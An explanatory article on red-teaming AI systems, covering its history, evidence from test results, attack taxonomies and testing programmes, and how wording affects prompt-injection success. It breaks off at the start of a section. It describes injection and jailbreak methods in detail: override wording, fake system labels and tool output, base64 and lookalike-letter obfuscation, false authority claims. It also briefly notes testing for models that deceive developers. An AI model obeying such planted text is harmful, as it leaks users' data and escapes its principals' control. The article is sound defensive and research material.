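# Red-Teaming AI Systems: Techniques, Catalogues, Selection and Coverage

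## What is red-teaming, and how does it differ from other tests?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs and situations that make an AI system behave harmfully. The red team, which may be people or programs, attacks the system on behalf of those responsible for it, who can then fix the faults, or at least assess them, before someone else finds them. The target may be a bare model or the whole application built around one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a terminology for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It calls red-teaming "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for problems such as unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse.

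### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, where red meant the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems, and by the 1990s other organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to do much the same. Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red-teaming has lost part of the earlier practice. The US Army's red-team school taught officers to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built.

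The first large red-teaming studies of language models came in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used one model to attack another. The attacking model wrote opening questions, a chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that recognises offensive text) flagged the offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, for a total of 18,444. The team then trained the attacking model by rewarding it when the chatbot replied offensively. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% of them containing the word "invisible".

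For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks on four kinds of model at three sizes. By an automatic harm-rater's scores, models trained on human preferences between answers became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Anthropic staff had informally found that they could get harmful output from the preference-trained model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the released data lack that type of attack.

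The term "red-teaming" has since broadened. NVIDIA lists manual work among the defining traits of red-teaming a language model, which would exclude what Perez and colleagues did. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) accepts the term as a "big-tent idea" but warns that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater".

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so two models, or two versions of one model, get comparable numbers. Red-teaming results are mostly not comparable in this way, because red teams change their attempts as they learn what the target does. NIST (2025) ran both kinds of test in a pilot evaluation. One application had to discuss television series without giving away plots. Its fixed test was three prompts about *Friends*. The human red-teamers worked without a script,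 trying to make the application reveal a spoiler or withhold harmless information.

Based on annotators' answers, that application scored 2.29 on a ten-point risk scale for the fixed prompts and 3.75 under attack. A meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.74 under attack, probably because its fixed prompts included some awkward ones (hamburgers, "the more raw, the better"). The pilot was small, but it makes it hard to think of red-teaming as simply a harsher benchmark, because the two methods try different inputs.

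Red-teaming and fixed tests can also give different results on whether a safety measure works. Anthropic's earlier fixed tests had suggested that a model became less toxic if its input began with fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. When Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack this model, it did about as badly as one without the sample conversations. Benchmarks are still cheap and repeatable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly for organisations short of time or expertise, but says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

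A penetration test is closer to red-teaming. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) describes it as a test in which authorised testers mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Penetration testers traditionally look for ways to break in, such as a weak password or a hole in a mail server, so they may miss attacks that misuse access a system already has. For example, an email assistant may have permission to read its user's inbox and send mail. An outsider could send the user a message containing text meant to make the assistant use those permissions to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address.

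Repairs also differ. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that ordinary software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, which a small code change often fixes, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They still want security testers and AI testers to work as one team, since real attackers go after whatever is weakest, whether in the model or the software. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports a more sceptical view, that attacking a model through prompts alone is closer to stress-testing software than to the older security practice. For the email assistant, Sinha and colleagues seem to be right, because the damage depends both on how the model treats the planted text and on whether the surrounding software lets mail go to an unknown address without asking the user.

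### What a failure proves, and what a clean result proves

If the meeting notes arrive at the outside address, and arrive again when the tester repeats the attack, the tester has shown that the fault is possible. If 520 attempts all fail, the tester could still have missed it. Even if each attempt had one chance in a thousand of working, all 520 would fail about 59% of the time ($0.999^{520} \approx 0.59$).

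Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far such a result should move a belief. Take two hypotheses, that the target fails at a rate $p_u$ or at a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. After $n$ independent attempts without a failure, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

With $n = 520$, $p_u = 0.001$ and $p_s = 0.0005$, the factor is 0.77, which is almost no evidence. One failure in the same 520 attempts would multiply the odds by 1.54, a somewhat larger shift.

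The imbalance between a clean run and a single failure depends on the failure rate, though. If the worse hypothesis is a failure rate of 1% and the better one is 0.5%, a clean run of 520 attempts cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis to about 7% of what they were. That makes it stronger evidence than a single failure, since even one failure in 520 is fewer than the worse hypothesis predicts. The two results carry equal weight when the worse hypothesis is a rate of roughly 1.3 in a thousand. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones.

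All of this concerns how often a target fails. Kaur finds that failures and clean runs are not equally informative about whether it can fail at all. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the fault exists by $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a false alarm, while a clean run barely changes them.

The arithmetic also assumes attempts of fixed quality, and a good red team can do better. If a team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If a team breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failures provide no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

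### Goal, delivery, construction and search method

The attack on the email assistant has four properties that people often mix up, which causes most of the confusion about how many attacks exist. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates these properties.

| Property | In the email attack | A different choice, with the rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the attacker wants the target to do or reveal | The meeting notes go to an outside address | The assistant deletes a calendar entry |
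| Delivery: the route by which the attack reaches the target | The body of an email | A shared document that the assistant opens |
| Construction: how the text is built, apart from its goal and delivery | It resembles a notice from the application itself | It gives a plausible business reason for the request |
| Search method: how somebody found the attack | A tester wrote it by hand | A program generated variants and kept the ones that worked |

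One tester might file this message under data theft, another under email attacks, a third under impersonation and a fourth under manual red-teaming. All four would be right, but a list that mixed these labels would count the same message four times. Defenders run into the same problem, because a filter on email bodies closes one delivery route, but the same text may still work from a shared document. Damianakis and Psounis regard several of the newest attacks, including instructions hidden in the descriptions of an assistant's software tools, as familiar constructions delivered through new channels.

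The four are not perfectly independent. For example, some search algorithms produce strings of characters that no person would think of writing, so the search method affects the construction. But a tester can usually change one and hold the others constant, as a controlled comparison requires.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The model inside an application receives one stream of text containing the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any data the application has fetched, such as emails or web pages. Vassilev and colleagues identify the lack of separate channels for instructions and data as the weakness, and compare it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

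A prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of the application or its user. It is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it arrives in data that the system reads. The planted email is an indirect injection, and it can work even if the user does nothing wrong. Such attacks also affect deployed products. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, an exploit that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the user.

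A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what it was safety-trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are defined by this goal, while injections are defined by their method, which is to override an application's instructions. Neither category contains the other. If a customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because models aren't safety-trained to refuse such recommendations. The "grandma" exploit asks a model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden instructions. If the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no application instructions to override. A message that overrides a system prompt to get forbidden content is both.

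Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower definition, reserving "jailbreak" for attacks by the system's own user, so a planted email that made the assistant write forbidden content would not count. Their definition covers how the attack is delivered as well as its goal. The wider definition, based only on the goal, seems more useful to a tester. Either way, the distinction matters in practice, because training an email assistant to refuse dangerous requests does little against a planted message that asks it to send meeting notes, which is part of its ordinary work.

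### Access to the target

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see and change. Testers record this in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how many tries they get. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. One with grey-box access has somewhat more than this, such as the system prompt or the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can use them to compute how each change to the input would shift the output, or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

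Vassilev and colleagues distinguish what attackers know from what they control, and the email attack shows why. The outsider controls the text of one message in the inbox and may never see the assistant's reply. A red team testing the same assistant can read every reply, and often the system prompt too. This extra access speeds up the search for attacks, but a success that depended on it does not show that an outsider would have succeeded.

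It may still matter, because attacks computed on a model with public weights sometimes also work on closed models. And when a developer publishes the weights, everyone has white-box access and, as Sinha and colleagues note, the developer can no longer fix the copies already released.

### Why nobody can try everything

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$ different strings of 50 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had tested a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{100}$ made sense, there would still be $10^{150}$ to test.

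Successful attacks are rare even when people write them and are trying to win. Damianakis and Psounis gathered the distinct submissions to two public attack contests, one of them against an email assistant, and found that about 2% had achieved their objective. Sampling strings at random would do far worse, and making small changes to a known attack tends to find only similar attacks. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful attacks lie in widely separated clusters, one for each way of constructing them. If so, a tester can cover far more kinds of attack by trying a few from each cluster, which requires a catalogue of the clusters.

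## What does a red-teaming program cover, and who carries it out?

Before testers pick anything from a catalogue, someone has to decide what they will attack, which attackers they will imitate and what counts as success. Companies often call a red-teaming effort with a fixed scope an engagement or a campaign.

### One engagement, from scope to retest

A company that wants a red team to attack its email assistant before release first sets the scope. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the harm that could result and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Here the harm is a leak of confidential notes, so the scope has to include the inbox, the shared documents the assistant opens and the function that sends mail. The model's abilities can narrow the scope. If a small model can't read base64,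 a way of encoding data as letters and digits, there is little point in testing it with instructions encoded that way.

The threat model comes next. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking of each area "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the assistant, the answer might be that an outsider who can send email but can't see the replies causes a loss of meeting notes that harms the user and the user's colleagues. The company might also assume that this outsider gets twenty messages through before anyone notices. The red team then gets access, in this case to test accounts that contain invented notes and run the version the company plans to release.

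The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a violation. The obvious definition is that the notes reach an outside address without the user having asked for it, but some cases are unclear. The assistant might write the email and leave it in the drafts folder, or ask the user for approval but describe the message so misleadingly that most people would click yes. If the two sides don't settle these cases beforehand, the red team will be tempted to count them as successful attacks and the developers to count them as failed ones.

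During testing, the team might try several constructions in the body of an email and then move the ones that work into a shared document. The team has to repeat each attempt, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Microsoft's red team, for example, sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias.

Ahmad and colleagues usually ask testers to record the prompt, the output, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for it. For the email assistant, the record should also include every action the assistant took, since its reply to the user may look normal while it is leaking the notes. The severity rating depends on the damage and on how easily an outsider could cause it. A message that works before the user opens it is more severe than one that needs the user's approval, although organisations use different scales.

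At Microsoft, the red team finds faults and the product teams repair them. The email assistant's developers could train the model to ignore instructions inside emails, or change the software so that mail to an unfamiliar address always needs the user's approval. The software change looks more dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output.

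In the retest, the team replays the old attacks and then tries to get around the repair. If the assistant can edit the user's contacts, a planted message might first get it to add the outside address, so that the address is no longer unfamiliar. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds. In 2026 it released RAMPART, a testing tool built on its red-teaming software PyRIT. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) quotes the company as wanting safety to be "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint".

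Successful attacks can also become fixed tests for later versions. After people red-teamed the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts modelled on theirs. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the bad requests or rewritten them sufficiently.

### What programs test

For chemical, biological and cyber misuse, testers ask whether the model gives a would-be attacker meaningful help, for instance by saving time or replacing expertise. Judging this usually takes specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable at assessing replies in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

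Everyday harms include bias, bad medical advice and careless replies to people in distress, and many of them occur without an attacker. Microsoft's testers posed as users who had lost a relative or who talked about harming themselves, and asked an image generator for "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when someone works to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an adversary.

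Privacy testing checks whether a model reveals personal information or helps someone find it. Agent security testing covers attacks, such as the email attack, on agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. OpenAI has worked on agent security with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST that red-teamed its agent products. Some programs also test for misbehaviour that no attacker has prompted, such as a model deceiving its developers.

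No list of areas to test will be complete. People testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI then built a safeguard and a test for voices that differed from the approved ones.

### The bare model and the deployed product

Testing a model on its own may give very different results from testing the product that people will use, with its filters, tools and monitoring. If the product can't send mail outside the company, a model that obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in an email does little harm. Ordinary security holes in the software remain a risk even if the model ignores those instructions.

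Microsoft found a security flaw in a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could use a specially made file to make the server access internal resources. Testing the AI model would not have revealed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

Some attacks exploit both the model and the software. In another Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and running the script extracted private user data.

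Red-team findings also depend on which version of the system was tested, so a report that doesn't specify the version is hard to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages of access, starting with an early model without safeguards. Testing that model can reveal dangerous abilities while there is still time to plan around them, but it may be awkward to use, and its failures may not appear in the released product. Testing the released product shows how all the safeguards work together, including account monitoring, but by then users already have it.

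### Microsoft's account of 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack under five headings:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers are imitating, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps for repeating it.
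- **Weakness:** the fault that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

Where they can, the testers take the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATT&CK for computer systems generally and MITRE ATLAS for AI.

One of their illustrations is close to the running example. A scammer emails hidden instructions to a user whose assistant summarises mail, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The attack on the meeting notes also involves an outsider using indirect prompt injection, but it exploits two weaknesses. The model treats data as instructions, and the software sends mail without the user's approval. Listing both is useful because each needs its own fix. However, the label "prompt injection" gives little detail about how an attack is written, so two messages with quite different wording would get the same label.

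Of the study's eight lessons, the one most at odds with academic research is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. One model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions across an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast such tricks with gradient-based attacks, which usually require white-box access that most commercial products don't offer. The study also cites an analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a phishing detector. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping and stretching logos. This is decent evidence about what attackers do but weaker evidence about which attacks work best, since the study reports the team's experience and a few cases, without comparative success rates.

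Another lesson is that red-teaming can look for harms that no benchmark measures yet. The team wanted to know whether a model could run a phone scam by itself. They jailbroke it, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim. The test showed that somebody could build such a system, but it didn't measure how many people the system would fool.

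The team now relies heavily on automation to send prompts in bulk and score the replies, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the risks and judge the difficult cases. One reason people are still needed is language. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later training stage. All four are widely written languages, so the result is little evidence about smaller ones.

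The last lesson is that the work never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect anyone to make a model impossible to jailbreak. They borrow a more modest aim from computer security: to make an attack cost more than it is worth. By that standard, a repair to the email assistant can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker could eventually get past it.

### Who does the testing

An in-house team can start earliest and get the most access, since the company doesn't have to negotiate contracts or protect secrets from its own staff. But the team is also the least independent, and the company decides which findings to publish. Microsoft's study, for example, describes five cases from its 80-odd operations.

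Companies bring in outside experts for knowledge that their own staff lack. OpenAI has done so since DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4 it prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that OpenAI staff set the first priorities and the experts then refine or widen them. OpenAI has published some details of the testing in system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

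Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns of this kind take a lot of time and money, that reading disturbing material can harm the testers, and that experts who see a model early may get a head start in their own research or business. A more basic limitation is that the company picks the experts and the version they test, so their independence depends partly on its choices.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which began in July 2026, tries to involve more people in red-teaming. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, it consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join red-teaming work that needs a particular language or skill. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington's lab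 received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000. The labs can spend the money as they like, which protects their independence. But a gift of this size pays for only a little research, and it does not by itself give a lab access to unreleased products.

Specialised evaluation organisations can test models in more depth. They used to get a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause serious trouble inside the company during development and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

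Anthropic took a step towards this in October 2026, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them.

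Giving outside reviewers more access does not always mean that the public learns more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably because the earlier review used only a risk report that Anthropic had written, while the later one drew on information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Neither project was a red-team exercise, but outside red-teamers with similar access would probably face the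 same problem.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement, in which its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

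OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more of its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise, and on the published terms it seems to.

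Public competitions have the opposite strengths. In September 2024, the security company Gray Swan opened its Arena, where contestants compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 challenges, 147 models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes, or roughly 12 cents per conversation before the cost of running the platform. Gray Swan keeps the contestants' attacks and uses them in its own tests.

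Contests also attract people whom no company would have thought to invite. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community has about 15,000 members, judging by its chat channel. Members have become harder to keep because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection.

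Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored that contest, and Gray Swan also works privately for AI companies, so a public contest is not necessarily independent of the industry. Contestants see only models with safeguards in place. Gray Swan sometimes offers models without safeguards in private contests, but those participants go through vetting and sign nondisclosure agreements.

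| Testers | Access | Main cost | Independence | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Potentially everything, from the earliest versions | Permanent staff | Low | The company |
| Invited experts | Versions that the company selects | Experts' time and the company's support | Moderate, since the company selects the experts | Mostly the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and records within an agreed scope | Months of specialist work | Higher, but the company controls access | The evaluators, subject to redactions |
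| Public contestants | Guarded models in a simulated setting | Prizes and a platform | Varies with the sponsors | Mostly the organiser |

For the email assistant, a contest would be a cheap way to collect many different planted messages. It would be poorly suited to checking whether the company's monitoring would notice a real theft, because that check needs someone inside the company.

### Law and official guidance

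The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable allowed the European Commission to start imposing fines a year later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's models covered by the Act.

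The Act doesn't specify how many attacks are enough or who should carry them out. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their models. There are exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Act's testing duty and the code both apply to models, so a company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model would generally not have to do this testing, even though the planted email is an attack on the assistant.

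In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. A 2023 executive order told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that the company would work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures to make adversarial testing more systematic and reproducible, which suggests there was still no settled method in May 2026. Anthropic mentions that company signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

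### Red-teaming as reassurance

The term "red-teaming" can refer to an afternoon of trying rude questions on a chatbot or a four-month investigation inside a company. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues, criticizes this looseness. The paper compared red-teaming exercises and found that they differed in their purpose (which was often vague), what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it red-teamed a product without saying how thoroughly, and the public may assume the testing was more extensive than it was.

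Developers have accepted part of this criticism. Ahmad and colleagues cite it, agree that red-teaming is "not a panacea", and add that its findings go out of date as products change. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their five headings partly so that organisations can report findings in the same form, though they admit that such frameworks are often too restrictive.

Evaluators in late 2026 are responding more practically, by publishing the conditions they worked under. Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined to provide. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work. If evaluators follow through, readers will at least be able to tell a narrow test from a thorough one.

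Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning that someone other than the developer should decide how much risk is too much. The terms that Transluce lists cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, but they do not commit OpenAI to changing or delaying a model because of anything Transluce finds.

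## How does the wording of an attack change what a model does?

Rewording an attack can greatly change how often it succeeds, even when its goal and the route by which it reaches the model stay the same. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on an automated attacker, cites an experiment in which rewording a single data-leak attack raised its success rate against GPT-4o, an older model, from 0% to as much as 100%.

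The same two researchers, Damianakis and Psounis, had already proposed an explanation in their *SoK*, which introduced PIAtlas, a catalogue of ways to construct a prompt injection. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text could change the outcome. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions: whose words the text contains, whether they amount to an instruction, how much authority that instruction has, whether there are reasons to obey it, whether the request suits the role or world the model takes itself to be in, and what kind of reply to give. "Decisions" is shorthand for six features of the text that affect the model's behaviour, each of which an attacker can alter without changing the request.

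| Part of the text | What depends on it | Name in PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Whether the text counts as an order, and how it ranks against other orders | Instruction manipulation |
| The apparent source | Whose words the model treats them as | Structural spoofing |
| Legibility | Whether a filter can recognise what the model can read | Obfuscation |
| The reason to comply | Whether the request seems justified | Social engineering |
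| The situation | The role or world in which the model judges the request | Scenario framing |
| The form of the response | What the model can write in reply | Output coercion |

In the attack on the email assistant, the plainest version of the planted text is a single sentence asking for the meeting notes.

### Changing the instruction

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests.

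Post-training makes a model likely to act on instructions, but it doesn't reliably teach the model which ones to ignore. If a user asks for a summary of their inbox and one of the emails contains a request to send the user's notes somewhere, the model may send them. An attack can therefore work without any disguise or argument.

Attackers can also make the instruction harder to ignore. With an override, they tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions or declare one of its rules void. With task embedding, they present sending the notes as the last step of the summary, so that it looks like part of the user's task. With indirect phrasing, they describe sending the notes as something the assistant always does, so the text contains no command for a filter to detect.

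Research cited by Damianakis and Psounis gives some evidence of what happens inside the model during an injection. Certain attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, shifted their focus from the original instruction to the injected one.

Two kinds of defence target this mechanism. Instruction-hierarchy training trains the model on examples where it must rank the developer's instructions above the user's and give no authority to emails, web pages or tool output. Task-drift detection checks whether the model has started doing something other than what the user asked. Drift is probably harder to detect when the attacker has embedded the transfer in the user's own task.

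Anthropic found that teaching a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that the user had pasted in. If a user pasted a suspicious email into the chat and asked what it meant, such a model could follow any instructions in the email.

### Faking the source

During post-training, special tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's reply and each tool result begin. The model learns to treat text differently depending on these markers. Text that imitates the markers can therefore have some of the same effect on the model.

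An attacker might put a fake system label above the request for the notes, invent an earlier exchange in which the assistant agreed to send them, or imitate the output of a tool. In one *AUTOPI* test, a web page contained a fake error message that presented sending a link as the fallback, and an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-35B sent a colleague a phishing link. An attacker could similarly give the email assistant a fake notice that the summary had failed and that the notes had to go to the outside address instead.

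Of the six decisions, this one has the best interpretability evidence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to measure how strongly the model represented a piece of text as the user's. Attacks were more likely to succeed when the model represented the injected command more strongly as the user's, even among attacks that all claimed to come from the user. This correlation doesn't prove that the mistaken representation causes the failure, but the measurement is available before the model writes any tokens, so it might serve as a warning.

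Faking the source can also work better than a broader attack. Damianakis and Psounis report Google DeepMind figures showing that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker could only invent conversation turns. The general attacker could also have invented turns, so its search evidently didn't make full use of that technique.

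The matching defence is to separate instructions from data more clearly. A developer can mark everything that comes from an email as untrusted, or train the model to take instructions from one field and data from another. Spotlighting, a marking method, has not worked well by itself, since attackers who adapted to it reached success rates of 95% or more.

### Hiding the meaning from inspection

Many applications filter incoming text before the model acts on it. The filter often recognises only plain text, mostly in English, while the model can also read French, misspelled words, computer code and common encodings. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, traces this gap to how models generalise. Training data gives a model abilities that its developers didn't plan for, and safety training covers these abilities thinly.

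An attacker could exploit the gap by writing the request for the notes in base64, swapping some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, or splitting the request into harmless fragments for the model to join. Translating the request can also be enough. In the *AUTOPI* tests, an instruction written entirely in French succeeded in a travel scenario where the benchmark's standard attack had failed.

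Safety training in more languages helps, but unevenly. Lin and colleagues describe an early experiment in which it reduced harmful responses by 10–30% in widely used languages and by less than 10% in languages with little training data. Those models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

A filter can instead decode and normalise the text before inspecting it. Some filters also measure perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. This can help detect a string of encoded characters, but not a fluent French sentence, which would have ordinary perplexity.

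Hidden text can also get past the model's own safety training. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case study in which researchers traced a jailbreak through a model's internal computations. The attacker had hidden a harmful request in the first letters of a series of words, and the model did not identify the request until it had spelled it out. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a model can decode a request without recognising it as harmful.

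### Giving a reason to comply

Pretraining data contains many examples of persuasion, such as orders from bosses and pleas for help, and of people giving in to it. Post-training then rewards the model for being helpful. Damianakis and Psounis think this combination gives models a human susceptibility to social pressure.

The outsider could claim to be the system administrator, say that the company's record-keeping rules require a copy of the notes, or set a deadline a few minutes away. Reasons like these are hard to filter because legitimate emails contain them too. EchoLeak, the exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, used compliance as a pretext and addressed its instructions to the human recipient, which helped it get past a classifier.

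Attackers rely on this mechanism. In the *AUTOPI* comparison, one rival program had been trained to maximise its success rate, and more than 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. Nearly all of them also presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, so it is unclear how much the claim of authority contributed. Damianakis and Psounis cite no interpretability research on how models weigh reasons.

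Developers can train a model to resist persuasion, but checking the claim outside the prompt seems more dependable. If an email says that the user has agreed to share the notes, the software can ask the user. As long as the software writes the question itself, the email's wording can't change the user's answer.

### Changing the apparent situation

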